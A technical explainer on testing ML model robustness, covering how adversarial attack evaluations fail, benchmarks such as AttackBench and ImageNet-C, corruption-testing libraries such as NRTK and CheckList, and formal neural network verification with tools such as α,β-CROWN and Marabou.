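A fixed ensemble does not show why an attack failed. In *Indicators of Attack Failure*, Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021) borrowed the idea of debugging from ordinary software and wrote six automatic checks, each with a suggested repair.

| Problem | Check | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| The gradient is missing | Is the gradient zero, or does computing it cause an error? | Use BPDA |
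| The gradient is unreliable | Does the loss vary by 10% or more, on average, at 100 random points very close to the input? | Use EOT |
| The code discards a success | Did an earlier step fool the model although the final one did not? | Return the best point found |
| The attack stops too early | Did the last ten steps bring at least 1% of the total improvement in the loss? | Add steps or enlarge them |
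| The attack ignores part of the defence | Does the altered input fool a simplified copy of the model but not the real one? | Attack the complete defence |
| The search is stuck | Does the attack fail even with an unlimited budget? | Change the loss |

The developer checks the gradient on a small sample first, because running a full attack with a useless gradient wastes time. The other checks come after the attack. Software can apply most of the repairs, but someone who understands the defence usually has to design a new loss or include a missing component.

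An error in widely used code can make an attack discard its successes. Pintor and colleagues found that some implementations of the PGD attack returned the last point they tried, even if an earlier one had fooled the model. The error was in CleverHans 4.0.0, ART 1.11.0, Foolbox 3.3.3 and Torchattacks 3.2.6. When they repeated one defence's original test, it affected 23% of the images. A developer using one of these versions, or an older one, should keep track of the best point found during the search, which a small wrapper around the attack can do.

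The paper then re-examined seven published defences, using 100 test images for each. The table gives the share of images that survived each of three attacks: the original attack, the stronger of the two APGD versions, and an attack repaired using the checks.

| Defence | Original attack | APGD | Repaired attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation (training that flattens the loss) | 95% | 0% | 1% |
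| k-winners-take-all (keeps only the largest outputs of each layer) | 67% | 28% | 9% |
| Random image transformations | 32% | 12% | 0% |
| Ensemble of diverse networks | 48% | 0% | 0% |
| Detector of unstable predictions | 77% | 3% | 1% |
| JPEG compression with a layer that distorts gradients | 74% | 51% | 1% |
| Deep neural rejection (can refuse to classify an input) | 75% | 2% | 3% |

Without any adjustment, APGD came within two percentage points of the repaired attack against distillation, the ensemble and the two defences that detect or reject suspicious inputs. It needed both losses, cross-entropy and DLR, to do so. Against distillation, for example, the model still classified 99% of the images correctly when APGD used cross-entropy, and none when it used DLR.

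APGD did much worse against k-winners-take-all, random transformations and JPEG compression, three defences that make the gradient noisy, random or unavailable. The gap was 50 points for JPEG compression, where APGD could attack only a copy of the model without the defence.

### Adaptive attacks

An adaptive attack is tailored to a particular defence. For example, the repaired attack on JPEG compression approximates the gradient through the compression step, and the repaired attack on deep neural rejection avoids pushing images into the "reject" category, where the original attack often got stuck. No fixed ensemble of attacks can include such adjustments for every defence.

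The full AutoAttack ensemble is stronger than APGD alone, but it has the same limitation. In Croce and Hein's tests, it reduced the accuracy of a k-winners-take-all model to 18.5%. Most of that drop came from Square Attack, which reached 20.4% on its own, while FAB left accuracy at its clean value of 79.28%. The repaired attack lowered accuracy to 9%, though on a much smaller sample. For random defences, Croce and Hein offer a version of AutoAttack that averages 20 gradients at each step, so a developer who runs the standard version on such a model is using the wrong test.

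Researchers can also misjudge a defence when good guidelines are available. Pintor and colleagues cite 2020 work by Tramèr and others that found overestimated robustness in 13 defences, all published after Carlini and colleagues' evaluation guidelines. Some newer tools automate part of the work of adapting an attack to a defence. Adaptive AutoAttack, by Yao and colleagues, tries many attack settings and loss functions. It outperforms AutoAttack by some margin but needs far more computation. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* describes a method that automatically builds an ensemble from AutoAttack's component attacks. Such tools can choose among known techniques, but testing a defence may require one that nobody has programmed.

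It is harder to say how many current robustness scores are wrong. Pintor and colleagues ran APGD with an unlimited budget on six more recent defences, five of them from RobustBench. It failed on between two and five of ten images for each RobustBench model and on all ten for the sixth model, so they called all six evaluations unreliable. This conclusion seems too strong, because they did not produce an attack that lowered the models' accuracy at the usual budget, and a search that fails with a huge budget may still work well with a small one. In a later benchmark, once the search could vary the budget, APGD eventually succeeded on essentially every image against a model trained with the same method as the sixth.

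### AttackBench

The later benchmark, *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024), tests the attacks themselves. It compared 102 implementations of gradient attacks, from six libraries and from the attacks' original authors, on five CIFAR-10 networks and four ImageNet networks. It ran the attacks on the full CIFAR-10 test set and 5,000 ImageNet images. The paper claims more than 800 configurations and gives a total of 815 experiments, but the counts it lists, 510 for CIFAR-10 and 140 for ImageNet, add up to 650.

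Each attack could make at most 2,000 queries per image. Running the model counted as one query and computing a gradient as another, so a typical attack could take about 1,000 steps. AttackBench wraps the model to count the queries and save the best adversarial example. Once an attack reaches the limit, the wrapper returns correct predictions and zero gradients, which stops the attack's progress without changing its code. Saving the best example also removes the last-point error, where an attack returns its final point instead of the best one it found, so some libraries may do worse in ordinary use than in the benchmark.

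AttackBench scores each attack by the area under the model's security evaluation curve, which is small if accuracy falls quickly as the budget grows. For each image, the benchmark takes the smallest successful perturbation found by any attack, and combines these into the curve of an imaginary best attack. The optimality of a real attack on one model is

optimality = (C × E − A) / (C × E − B)

Here C is the model's clean accuracy, and E is the smallest budget at which the best attack reduces accuracy to zero. A is the area under the real attack's curve up to E, and B is the area under the best attack's curve. C × E is the area that would remain if an attack never succeeded. The formula therefore divides the area the real attack removed by the area the best attack removed.

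Suppose clean accuracy is 0.9 and E is 10, so C × E is 9. If the best attack leaves an area of 3 and the attack being scored leaves 4.5, optimality is 4.5/6, or 75%. A score of 100% means the attack matched the best known result on every image, which may still fall short of the true optimum. AttackBench ranks the attacks by their average score over the models for each dataset. No attack averaged 100%, which supports using several attacks together.

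The choice of library made a large difference. For the L1 norm on CIFAR-10, APGD scored 90.9% in its original code and 26% in ART. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) attributes the higher score to Adversarial Library (AdvLib), but the detailed results in *AttackBench* match the original code. The gap between ART and the original code was smaller under other norms. ART scored 77.5% for L∞, against 97.5% for the original, and its L2 results average about 72%, against 93%.

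The L1 gap was traced to a default setting rather than a coding error. ART started each APGD run from five random points, while the original and AdvLib versions used one. AttackBench runs APGD repeatedly to find the smallest budget that works, so the extra starts used up the 2,000 queries before the search could try smaller budgets. For a developer who tests a single budget without a query limit, the main effect of the extra starts would probably be a longer run. The comparison may also involve different algorithms, since the 90.9% comes from a version of APGD designed for the L1 norm. The 2025 summary repeats the 26% figure without a new test of ART, so developers should check the default in their own version and set the number of restarts themselves.

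An attack's original code can also be the worse choice. On ImageNet, AdvLib's APGD scored 95.9% for L2 and 97% for L∞, while the original scored 36.2% and 39.1%. The original used cross-entropy loss by default, and AdvLib used DLR loss.

Cinà and colleagues report finding five programming errors and describe three. The original code of the Brendel–Bethge attack crashes if some starting points do not fool the model. DeepFool in Torchattacks fails on a batch if an image's label equals the number of classes, and Foolbox's L0 version of FMN crashes during projection. These errors at least stop the program. An attack that finishes normally with a poor default setting is more dangerous because it produces a believable accuracy figure.

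### A procedure for developers

A developer can catch many of these faults with a few extra runs:

1. Compute the gradient on about ten inputs before the main attack. If it is zero or changes sharply between neighbouring points, look for rounding, compression or randomness in the model, and use BPDA or EOT.
2. Run several different attacks on the complete model, including any detector or input filter. AutoAttack is a reasonable start for images. Count an input as robust only if every attack fails.
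3. Double the number of steps. If robust accuracy falls noticeably, the first run stopped too early.
4. Raise the budget until accuracy reaches zero. With pixel values from 0 to 1, an L∞ budget of 0.5 can turn every image the same grey. A model with ten equally common categories can then get at most 10% right against a perfect attack, so a much higher figure means that the search is failing.
5. Run a query-only attack such as Square Attack. If it beats the gradient attacks, the gradient is probably masked.
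6. If the model has an unusual defence, write an attack for it or ask someone outside the team to do so.
7. Record the library version, norm, budget, loss, step size, number of steps and restarts, input scaling and number of test inputs. Another developer needs all of these to repeat the test, and defaults can change between versions.

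## How do tools test a model against noise, weather, typing errors and other ordinary changes?

A corruption test applies changes that the developer chose in advance, such as fog, sensor noise or typing errors, and measures how much accuracy the model loses as they grow stronger. An attack instead searches for the most damaging change within a set limit. A corruption test needs only the model's predictions, so it works on almost any model. Choosing the changes is the difficult part. Artificial fog may hide an object so completely that the original label no longer applies, or it may differ so much from real fog that the developer learns little about how the model performs on foggy days.

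### The testing loop

Suppose a port wants a model to sort photographs from a harbour camera by type of vessel, and has 1,000 labelled photographs from clear days. A test against haze has five steps:

1. Choose a transformation, here one that adds haze to a photograph.
2. Choose the severities, here five levels that cover the haze the harbour actually gets.
3. Apply each level to all 1,000 photographs, keep the labels, and run the model.
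4. Plot accuracy against severity.
5. Compare the curve with a requirement fixed before the test, here at least 85% accuracy in any haze in which ships still move.

| Haze level | 0 (clear) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 92% | 91% | 89% | 78% | 60% | 58% |

The model meets the requirement up to level 2. If the port stops traffic before haze reaches level 3, its failures from that level on do not matter. With 1,000 photographs, an accuracy near 85% has a margin of error of about two percentage points, so a result of 86% would not have established whether the model met the requirement.

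*Concepts of Robustness in Computer Vision*, a guide in the documentation for Kitware's Natural Robustness Toolkit (NRTK), explains how to read such curves. A sudden drop, like the one after level 2, means that a small change in conditions can cause a large loss. A flat stretch at the end, as between levels 4 and 5, means that the model has already lost the information it needs. If two models' curves cross, the better choice depends on which severities occur in use. The guide also advises teams to decide in advance how large a loss they can accept, because a two-point drop may be harmless for counting vehicles but serious for identifying threats.

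### ImageNet-C and its score

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, turned this loop into a standard test called ImageNet-C. They applied 15 corruptions to the validation images of ImageNet:

- **Noise:** Gaussian noise, shot noise and impulse noise
- **Blur:** defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom
- **Weather:** snow, frost, fog and brightness
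- **Digital:** contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression

Each of the 15 corruptions has five severities, so every image appears in 75 corrupted versions. Where possible, the code varies a corruption from image to image, for instance by generating a different fog cloud for each one. Because the set is fixed, researchers can no longer pick the corruptions their own model handles well. Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on these corruptions, because the benchmark should measure how a model performs on changes it was not trained on.

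Some corruptions are harder than others, so the benchmark divides a model's errors by those of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. For a corruption c, the corruption error (CE) is

CE(c) = sum of the model's error rates at severities 1 to 5 / sum of AlexNet's error rates at severities 1 to 5

The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average of the 15 CE values, written as a percentage. AlexNet scores 100 by definition, and lower is better. The following invented error rates, in percent, show the calculation for two corruptions:

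| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New model, fog | 20 | 25 | 30 | 35 | 40 | 150 |
| AlexNet, fog | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 80 | 300 |
| New model, noise | 30 | 45 | 60 | 75 | 90 | 300 |
| AlexNet, noise | 55 | 65 | 75 | 85 | 95 | 375 |

The CE is 50% for fog (150/300) and 80% for noise (300/375). If these were the only two corruptions, the mCE would be 65%. The model's plain average error is 45%, so scores from two papers are comparable only if both used the same formula.

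A model can have a good mCE just because it is more accurate in general. The relative mCE corrects for this by subtracting each model's clean error rate from every entry before dividing. Suppose the new model's clean error is 10% and AlexNet's is 35%. The fog ratio becomes (150 − 50)/(300 − 175), or 80%, and the noise ratio becomes (300 − 50)/(375 − 175), or 125%. The average is 102.5%, so corruption raises the new model's error slightly more than AlexNet's. Hendrycks and Dietterich saw the same pattern in real models. ResNet-50, a widely used network from 2015, had an mCE of 76.7, but most of its advantage over AlexNet came from its lower clean error.

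More recent scores come from *DINOv3* (2025), which compares large image models by training a simple classifier on top of each one. On the corrupted images of ImageNet-C, where a lower score is better, DINOv3 scores 19.6 and its predecessor, DINOv2, scores 24.1. Two models trained on captioned images, PEcore and SigLIP 2, score 22.7 and 30.0. SigLIP 2 is slightly more accurate than DINOv3 on clean images (89.1% against 88.4%) but does much worse on corrupted ones, so clean accuracy would have been a poor guide to choosing between them.

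An average over severities can also hide differences between models. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025), every model's ImageNet-C results worsen with severity, but some worsen more than others. A medium-sized vision transformer and a larger CLIP model are almost level at severity 1, with scores of 7.1 and 7.2 (higher is worse). At severity 5, the vision transformer scores 50.1 and the CLIP model 40.8.

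### General image packages

A developer can run the same 15 corruptions on other images with imagecorruptions, a small Python package. One function takes an image, the name of a corruption and a severity from 1 to 5, so looping over the corruptions and severities produces all 75 versions. According to PyPI's *imagecorruptions* page, the package extends Hendrycks's code to images of any size and to greyscale. It also contains four extra corruptions, which developers can use to test a model trained on the first 15.

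Albumentations has a much larger set of transformations, but it is mainly for augmentation, which means varying training images at random. For a test, the developer has to remove most of that randomness by applying each transformation with probability 1, narrowing its range to one value and fixing the seed. Otherwise the mix of severities depends on how the library samples them. For example, Albumentations' *Frequently Asked Questions* page notes that a scaling factor drawn evenly from 0.5 to 2 enlarges images more often than it shrinks them. The share of enlargements should be two thirds, not the 75% given on the page, because the range above 1 is twice as long as the range below it. Licensing may also affect the choice. The maintained version, AlbumentationsX, requires users to accept the AGPL, an open-source licence with source-sharing conditions, or make a commercial agreement. The older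 package keeps its permissive MIT licence but ended at version 2.0.8.

AugLy covers images, audio, video and text. Its more than 100 transformations include edits that people make on social media, such as turning a picture into a meme, adding emojis or reposting a screenshot, according to PyPI's *AugLy* page. This makes it a better choice than ImageNet-C for testing a model that moderates uploaded pictures, which may never show the frost that ImageNet-C simulates. *AugLy Data Augmentations for Adversarial Robustness* (Papakipos, 2022) used the library to find weaknesses in well-known image classifiers.

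### Modelling the camera

An engineer can't relate a severity of 3 to a particular camera or amount of vibration. The NRTK (2026) documentation describes a toolkit that instead simulates changes in physical quantities, such as focal length, aperture, pixel spacing and atmospheric turbulence. The toolkit uses pyBSM, an open-source model of how light travels to a sensor and how the sensor records it. Kitware developed NRTK with funding from the US Defense Department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, largely for aerial and satellite images.

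When a tool uses physical units, engineers can take test settings from specifications and measurements. If a camera shakes by 8 millionths of a radian while photographing something 10 km away, its line of sight moves by about 8 cm at the target. If each pixel covers 3 cm, the shake smears the image over almost three pixels. With the same camera, distance does not change the blur in pixels, because the smear and the ground that each pixel covers grow in proportion. The same vibration blurs the image over more pixels if each pixel covers a smaller angle, as with a longer focal length or smaller pixels. The code example on the page for Kitware's *Natural Robustness Toolkit (NRTK)* takes the strength of the shaking in two directions and the ground distance per pixel, and returns a blurred image.

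NRTK calls each such transformation a perturber. To draw a curve, a developer uses a perturbation factory, which creates a series of perturbers that differ in one or more settings, as checkmaite's *NRTK Tutorial* explains. The engineer can also use these curves to compare cameras before anyone builds them, for example to check whether a cheaper lens would reduce detection too much.

| Package | Data | Typical changes | How the user sets the strength |
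|---|---|---|---|
| imagecorruptions | Images | The 15 ImageNet-C corruptions | Level 1 to 5 |
| Albumentations | Images, video, 3D scans | Cropping, rotation, colour, noise | A range for each transformation |
| AugLy | Images, audio, video, text | Memes, emojis, screenshots | Settings for each transformation |
| NRTK | Mainly still images | Vibration, defocus, haze, turbulence, lens and sensor changes | Often physical quantities |

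Physical modelling does not guarantee realistic images. NRTK's *Validation and Trust* page (last updated February 2026) lists the code's correctness as verified, but the realism and independent validation of its images as still in progress. It warns that applying blur and then noise may not reproduce a scene in which both arise together, and that the default settings assume ordinary colour images, not infrared or radar. Kitware recommends NRTK for early screening and for comparing models, but advises against using it for certification or as the only validation. These limits are sensible and apply at least as strongly to the simpler packages.

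### Text

Typing errors are the closest equivalent in text to image noise. A tool can swap adjacent letters, drop a letter or replace one with a letter next to it on the keyboard, and the number of errors per sentence measures the severity. Many other ordinary changes in language, such as negating a sentence or changing a name, have no severity scale, so text tools rely more on individual rules.

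CheckList, which Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues introduced in *Beyond Accuracy* (2020), borrows from software testing. The developer lists the abilities a model needs, such as handling negation or ignoring typing errors, and writes tests of three types for them:

- **A minimum functionality test** checks simple cases with known answers. For a model that classifies reviews, a template such as "I didn't [like / enjoy / love] the [food / room / film]" produces nine sentences, all of which should come out negative.
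- **An invariance test** makes a change that should not affect the answer. If "The flight to Chicago was late" becomes "The flight to Dallas was late", the predicted sentiment should stay the same.
- **A directional expectation test** makes a change that should move the answer in a known direction, or at least not in the opposite one. After the developer adds "The bathroom was filthy" to a hotel review, the model's score for "positive" should not rise.

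CheckList reports the share of cases that fail each test. Only the first type of test needs correct labels, so a developer can run the other two on unlabelled text from real users. In one of Ribeiro and colleagues' experiments, practitioners with CheckList wrote twice as many tests as those without it and found almost three times as many bugs.

Three toolkits from 2021 collect ready-made changes for text. TextFlint has general changes, such as typing errors, and others written for a particular task. If a model judges what a review says about the staff, TextFlint can turn "friendly staff but slow service" into "rude staff and slow service" and change the correct label to match. NL-Augmenter is a community collection of 117 transformations and 23 filters that select part of a dataset, such as long sentences. Robustness Gym brings four kinds of test under one interface: transformations, attacks,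 existing test sets and subpopulations (groups of examples with something in common). Tests on subpopulations use unaltered text, so they avoid errors introduced by changing it.

### Does the label still apply?

A corruption test assumes that the correct answer stays the same when the input changes. If 10% of the altered inputs have lost their original meaning, a perfect model could score as low as 90%, and the developer would mistake the missing 10 points for a weakness. If a replaced word reverses the meaning of a sentence, an invariance test also passes a model that ignores the word and fails one that correctly changes its answer.

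A tool that replaces whole words can change a text's meaning or introduce grammatical errors. The clearest evidence comes from synonym replacement. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020), Morris, Lifland and colleagues examined two such attacks, one of them TextFooler, and found that they often changed the meaning of the text and that 38% of the altered texts contained new grammatical errors. When the researchers tightened the constraints to match human judgements of meaning and grammar, the attack success rate fell by more than 70 percentage points. A random typing error is less likely to do this much damage, because attacks search for unusual wordings.

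The more severely an image is corrupted, the greater the risk that its object can no longer be recognised. ImageNet-C keeps the original label at all five severity levels, although Hendrycks and Dietterich acknowledge that fog often obscures an object's class. They also cite Dodge and Karam's experiments, in which people recognised noisy and blurred images better than neural networks did. This supports using such images as tests but does not prove that people can recognise every image at level 5. For street scenes, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues considered level 1 too weak and level 5 too strong, and used level 3 in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (2025).

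The labels may need to change too. When a developer rotates a photograph, the boxes that mark objects in it have to rotate with it. Albumentations can move the boxes along with the image for only some transformations, so the developer has to check which ones.

A developer can check whether altered inputs are still recognisable by showing people a sample from each severity level, without the originals, and asking them for the label. If people recognise 98% of the harbour photographs at haze level 3 but only 65% at level 5, the model's 58% at level 5 is not much worse than human accuracy. The developer can drop that level or report human accuracy beside the model's.

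Tools can also measure stability, which requires no labels. Hendrycks and Dietterich's second benchmark, ImageNet-P, turns each image into a sequence of more than 30 frames in which the image slides, tilts or brightens in tiny steps. The flip probability is the share of steps at which the model's answer changes, so three changes in 30 steps give a flip probability of 10%. *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (2026) tests the CLIP and DINOv2 models by comparing the list of numbers a model uses to represent an image before and after a change. A model that always gives the same wrong answer is perfectly stable, so neither measure can replace accuracy.

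### Do synthetic results predict real ones?

Real data often differs from training data in ways that no corruption package imitates. WILDS, a benchmark by Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2021), collects ten datasets with shifts of this kind, such as new hospitals, new camera locations and later years. In one, a standard model that detects tumours in tissue images is about 93% accurate on images from the hospitals in its training data and about 70% accurate at a new hospital. Differences in how hospitals stain and scan tissue probably account for much of the gap, which a test with simulated fog or snow would not have revealed.

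The largest comparison of synthetic and real shifts gives little reason to trust corruption scores in general. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, evaluated 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions. They first separated robustness from general accuracy. Imagine that one model falls from 80% to 75% on new data, while another falls from 90% to 76%. The second still scores higher, but only because it started higher. Taori and colleagues therefore define

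effective robustness = accuracy on the shifted data − accuracy expected from the model's clean accuracy

Effective robustness is a model's accuracy on new data minus the accuracy expected from its clean accuracy, as estimated from 78 ordinary models. If ordinary models with 80% clean accuracy usually score 67% on the new data, a model with the same clean accuracy that scores 75% has an effective robustness of 8 points.

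One of the real shifts was ImageNetV2, a new set of photographs that other researchers collected by repeating ImageNet's original procedure. People do about equally well on both sets, so unclear labels cannot explain the models' drop in accuracy. Robustness to corruptions had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2, where 1 means a perfect linear relationship and 0 means none. For robustness to PGD attacks, the correlation was −0.05. Robustness to some individual corruptions, such as brightness and Gaussian blur, predicted robustness to shifts between datasets better than the average over all corruptions did, but no single corruption was a reliable predictor across all the real shifts.

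Agnihotri and colleagues reach a more favourable conclusion for driving scenes. They trained segmentation models, which assign a category to every pixel, on Cityscapes, a collection of street photographs. They compared the models' scores under the 15 synthetic corruptions with their scores on ACDC, a set of real photographs of similar streets at night and in fog, rain and snow.

| Synthetic change | Real condition | Correlation |
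|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 corruptions | All of ACDC | 0.759 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

The worst score across the corruptions predicted the real results slightly better than the average score did. Developers can't choose a transformation by its name alone. Artificial frost predicted performance in real fog much better than artificial fog did, possibly because the frost effect lays a semi-transparent picture over the whole scene.

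The two studies disagree less than they seem to. Agnihotri and colleagues correlate raw scores, which raises the correlation because a generally better model tends to do better on both tests. Taori and colleagues remove that effect. The real images also differ, since ACDC contains weather that the corruptions try to imitate, whereas ImageNetV2 contains ordinary photographs. Corruption scores can therefore help a team choose between models for bad weather, but they are weak evidence of how models handle unrelated changes.

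Agnihotri and colleagues' own results for fog and night contradict their claim that researchers no longer need to collect images in the wild. Even a perfect correlation would only show that the models keep the same order. If every model lost 5 points in artificial snow and 25 in real snow, the correlation would be perfect, but a team that relied on the synthetic test would underestimate the loss in real snow by 20 points.

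Taori and colleagues cite a similar finding for text. Belinkov and Bisk compared artificial changes to words with natural ones and found limited transfer between the two. A team that has its users' real spelling mistakes should therefore test with those.

### Choosing changes that matter

A team can begin by listing the conditions in which its system will work. *The SET Perceptual Factors Framework* (Williams, 2025) groups the factors that affect a robot's perception under the robot itself, its environment and its target. For the harbour camera, a vibrating mast belongs to the first group, haze to the second and an unusually painted ship to the third. The team can find more factors in maintenance records, weather logs and past errors, and by asking the people who operate the camera.

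The next task is to match each condition to a tool. NRTK's *Operational Risk Factors in Computer Vision* does this for common camera problems. It links vibration to a jitter perturber, water drops on the lens to a droplet perturber, and fog or mist to a haze perturber that accepts a depth map, so distant objects can fade more than near ones. It also lists problems for which NRTK has no perturber, including shadows, glare, clouds, dirt on the lens and video compression faults. Sunlight on water makes glare a serious concern in a harbour, so the port would have to collect real photographs of it, because testing only the conditions NRTK supports would miss it.

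Measurements should set the range. If ships move only when visibility is above 500 metres, the port can simulate haze down to that limit and ignore anything thicker. How often each condition occurs matters too. ImageNet-C gives all 15 corruptions equal weight, but a team can use its own frequencies. Suppose the harbour is clear for 80% of operating hours, has level 2 haze for 15% and level 4 haze for 5%. With the accuracies from the first table, average accuracy is

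0.80 × 92% + 0.15 × 89% + 0.05 × 60% ≈ 90%

The average is above the 85% requirement, but accuracy in the thickest haze is only 60%. The port needs both figures because a collision in thick haze, though rare, would be as serious as any other.

Finally, the team can check the simulation against a small set of real examples. The port might label 200 photographs from hazy days and group them by measured visibility. If the model gets 70% of them right where the simulation predicted 89%, the artificial haze is too mild or leaves out something, such as dim light or a wet lens. The port can then adjust the simulation or test that condition with real photographs only. Kitware's *NAML 2026* (2026) page points out that representative data can be too expensive, impractical or unethical to collect. Synthetic tests are most useful in those cases, but without representative data nobody can check how realistic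 they are.

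## Can software prove that a model is robust?

A verifier can rule out failures on inputs that attacks and corruption tests never tried, but it needs an exact description of the perturbation set. Most proofs cover only inputs close to a single example, so a proof for one photograph doesn't apply to the next. Verifiers can now prove or disprove robustness in most such cases for small networks and for a few large ones, but not for models as large as today's language models. Randomized smoothing, a statistical alternative, works on much larger models, but its guarantee holds only with high probability.

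### What a verifier takes in and returns

Most verifiers read the network from an ONNX file, a format to which PyTorch and other frameworks can export models. The property to be checked is usually written in VNN-LIB, a text format for limits on a network's inputs and outputs. In *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025) describe VNN-LIB as the de facto standard.

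A VNN-LIB file describes the failure that the developer wants to exclude. Suppose a network takes one number x between −1 and 1, and its output y should never exceed 1.5. The file asks whether any permitted x gives an output of 1.5 or more:

```
(declare-const X_0 Real)
(declare-const Y_0 Real)
(assert (>= X_0 -1.0))
(assert (<= X_0 1.0))
(assert (>= Y_0 1.5))
```

The verifier can return four answers:

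- "Unsat" (unsatisfiable) means that no permitted input produces the failure, so the property is proved.
- "Sat" (satisfiable) means that such an input exists, and the verifier returns it as a counterexample.
- "Unknown" means that the method finished without settling the question.
- "Timeout" means that the verifier ran out of time.

A "sat" result therefore means that the network can violate the requirement. Cordeiro and colleagues criticise VNN-LIB for making developers negate each requirement by hand. A developer who forgets and writes `<=` in the last line will immediately get "sat", even if the network is safe.

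Real files are much longer. A file that limits how far each of a photograph's 150,528 values may move needs 301,056 bounds, two for each value, and a condition that some wrong label scores at least as high as the correct one. Developers generate such files with a script. *Compiling High-Level Neural Network Specifications into VNN-LIB Queries* (Daggitt, Kokke and Atkey, 2024) describes a compiler that produces them from a more readable description.

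The original VNN-LIB format could describe only one network. It also could not compare outputs with inputs, so the developers of a benchmark on aircraft taxiing had to add a connection to their network that copied its inputs to its outputs. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) extends the format to several networks, several inputs and outputs, and hidden layers. A developer can now ask, for example, whether a compressed model always agrees with the original model.

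### Soundness and completeness

A verifier is sound if its proofs are always true, and complete if, given unlimited time, it always returns either a proof or a counterexample. A sound but incomplete verifier may return "unknown", but it is still useful because that answer doesn't mislead anyone. An unsound verifier can give a developer false confidence by reporting that a model is robust when it isn't.

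SobolBox, a tool by Sarthak Das, shows the danger of treating a failed search for counterexamples as a proof. It samples inputs, refines the ones with the most extreme outputs, and can report a proof if none of them breaks the property. Its own description calls these answers "high-confidence but unsound". *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports its results on 100 artificial problems whose answers the organisers knew in advance. SobolBox gave ten correct answers and received 33 penalties for wrong or unsupported ones.

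Even a sound method can produce a false proof if the program that implements it has a bug or rounds numbers carelessly.

### Three ways to bound an output

Take a network with two hidden neurons:

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), for x between −1 and 1

ReLU is a common building block of neural networks that keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with 0. At x = 0.3, the neurons output 0.3 and 0, so y = 0.3. At x = −0.3, they output 0 and 0.3, so y is again 0.3. The network computes the absolute value of x, so y never exceeds 1, and the property "y is at most 1.5" is true. A verifier has to prove this property without relying on this pattern.

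**Interval propagation** carries a lowest and a highest possible value through the network. Both x and −x lie between −1 and 1, so each neuron's output lies between 0 and 1. Adding the two ranges puts y between 0 and 2. This range is correct but too wide to prove the property. y could equal 2 only if x were 1 for one neuron and −1 for the other, and interval propagation does not track that both neurons receive the same x.

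The method is fast, and it is exact for a single weighted sum of independent inputs, such as the earlier two-number model. In deep networks, however, the slack from each layer carries into the next, and the final range can become too wide to be useful.

**Linear relaxation** replaces each ReLU with straight lines that lie above and below it. If the neuron's input z ranges from a negative number l to a positive number u, the upper line joins the two ends of the curve:

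ReLU(z) ≤ u × (z − l) / (u − l)

With l = −1 and u = 1, the lines for the two neurons are (x + 1)/2 and (−x + 1)/2. Their sum is

(x + 1)/2 + (−x + 1)/2 = 1

The two x terms cancel, so y is at most 1, which proves the property. CROWN (2018) applies this idea to deep networks. It works backwards from the output, replacing each neuron with a line until it has a single linear formula in the original inputs. The largest value of such a formula over a box of inputs is easy to compute.

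For the lower line, the verifier can use any slope α from 0 to 1, because ReLU(z) is never less than α × z. With slopes of 1 and 0 for the two neurons, the lower bound on y is x, which can be as low as −1. With equal slopes, the x terms cancel and the bound is 0, the true minimum. The version called α-CROWN tightens the bound by adjusting these slopes with gradient ascent, much as an attack adjusts an input.

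**Branch and bound** splits a problem that is too hard into easier parts. Here the verifier can split at x = 0. When x is between 0 and 1, −x is never positive, so the second neuron outputs 0 and interval propagation puts y between 0 and 1. The other half gives the same range, so y is at most 1 and simple intervals are now enough.

Larger networks often have too many inputs to split efficiently, so verifiers split on neurons instead. A neuron is unstable if its input can be either positive or negative within the perturbation set. The verifier considers the two cases separately, and in each one the ReLU is exactly linear. It drops a case once the bounds prove the property there and keeps splitting the rest. If necessary, it continues until no unstable neurons remain, which makes the method complete for ReLU networks. But 30 unstable neurons can produce more than a billion combinations. Larger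 perturbation budgets usually make more neurons unstable, which makes proofs harder and less likely to succeed.

If the property were "y is at most 0.9", splitting could not prove it, because it is false at x = 0.95. Many verifiers therefore first run an attack such as PGD, which may find a counterexample in a second and avoid a long search for a proof that does not exist.

### How the main verifiers work

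Alpha-beta-CROWN (α,β-CROWN) combines linear relaxation with branch and bound. Its bounds come from auto_LiRPA, a PyTorch library that handles convolutions, recurrent networks, transformers and functions other than ReLU. The α part tunes the slopes of the linear relaxation, and the β part uses the conditions created by splitting, such as "this neuron's input is positive", when calculating the bounds. It can split either inputs or neurons, and processes many subproblems together on a graphics processor. For some smaller networks, it passes the problem to a mixed integer solver, a general optimisation program that can handle yes-or-no choices exactly. Some tasks need Gurobi, a commercial solver.

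Marabou treats the network as a set of constraints. It uses a linear solver for the weighted sums, and splits a ReLU into its two cases when the linear solver alone cannot give an answer. It also tightens bounds to avoid unnecessary splits. Marabou builds on Reluplex, an early verifier for ReLU networks that researchers tested on an aircraft collision-avoidance system.

NeuralSAT borrows more heavily from logic solvers. When it finds that a combination of neuron cases is impossible, it records a rule that excludes the combination from the rest of the search. In the small example, x and −x cannot both be positive, so a solver can record that the two neurons are never active together. NeuralSAT uses approximate bounds to detect such conflicts. Its developers, Hai Duong and ThanhVu Nguyen, say it needs no tuning for individual problems.

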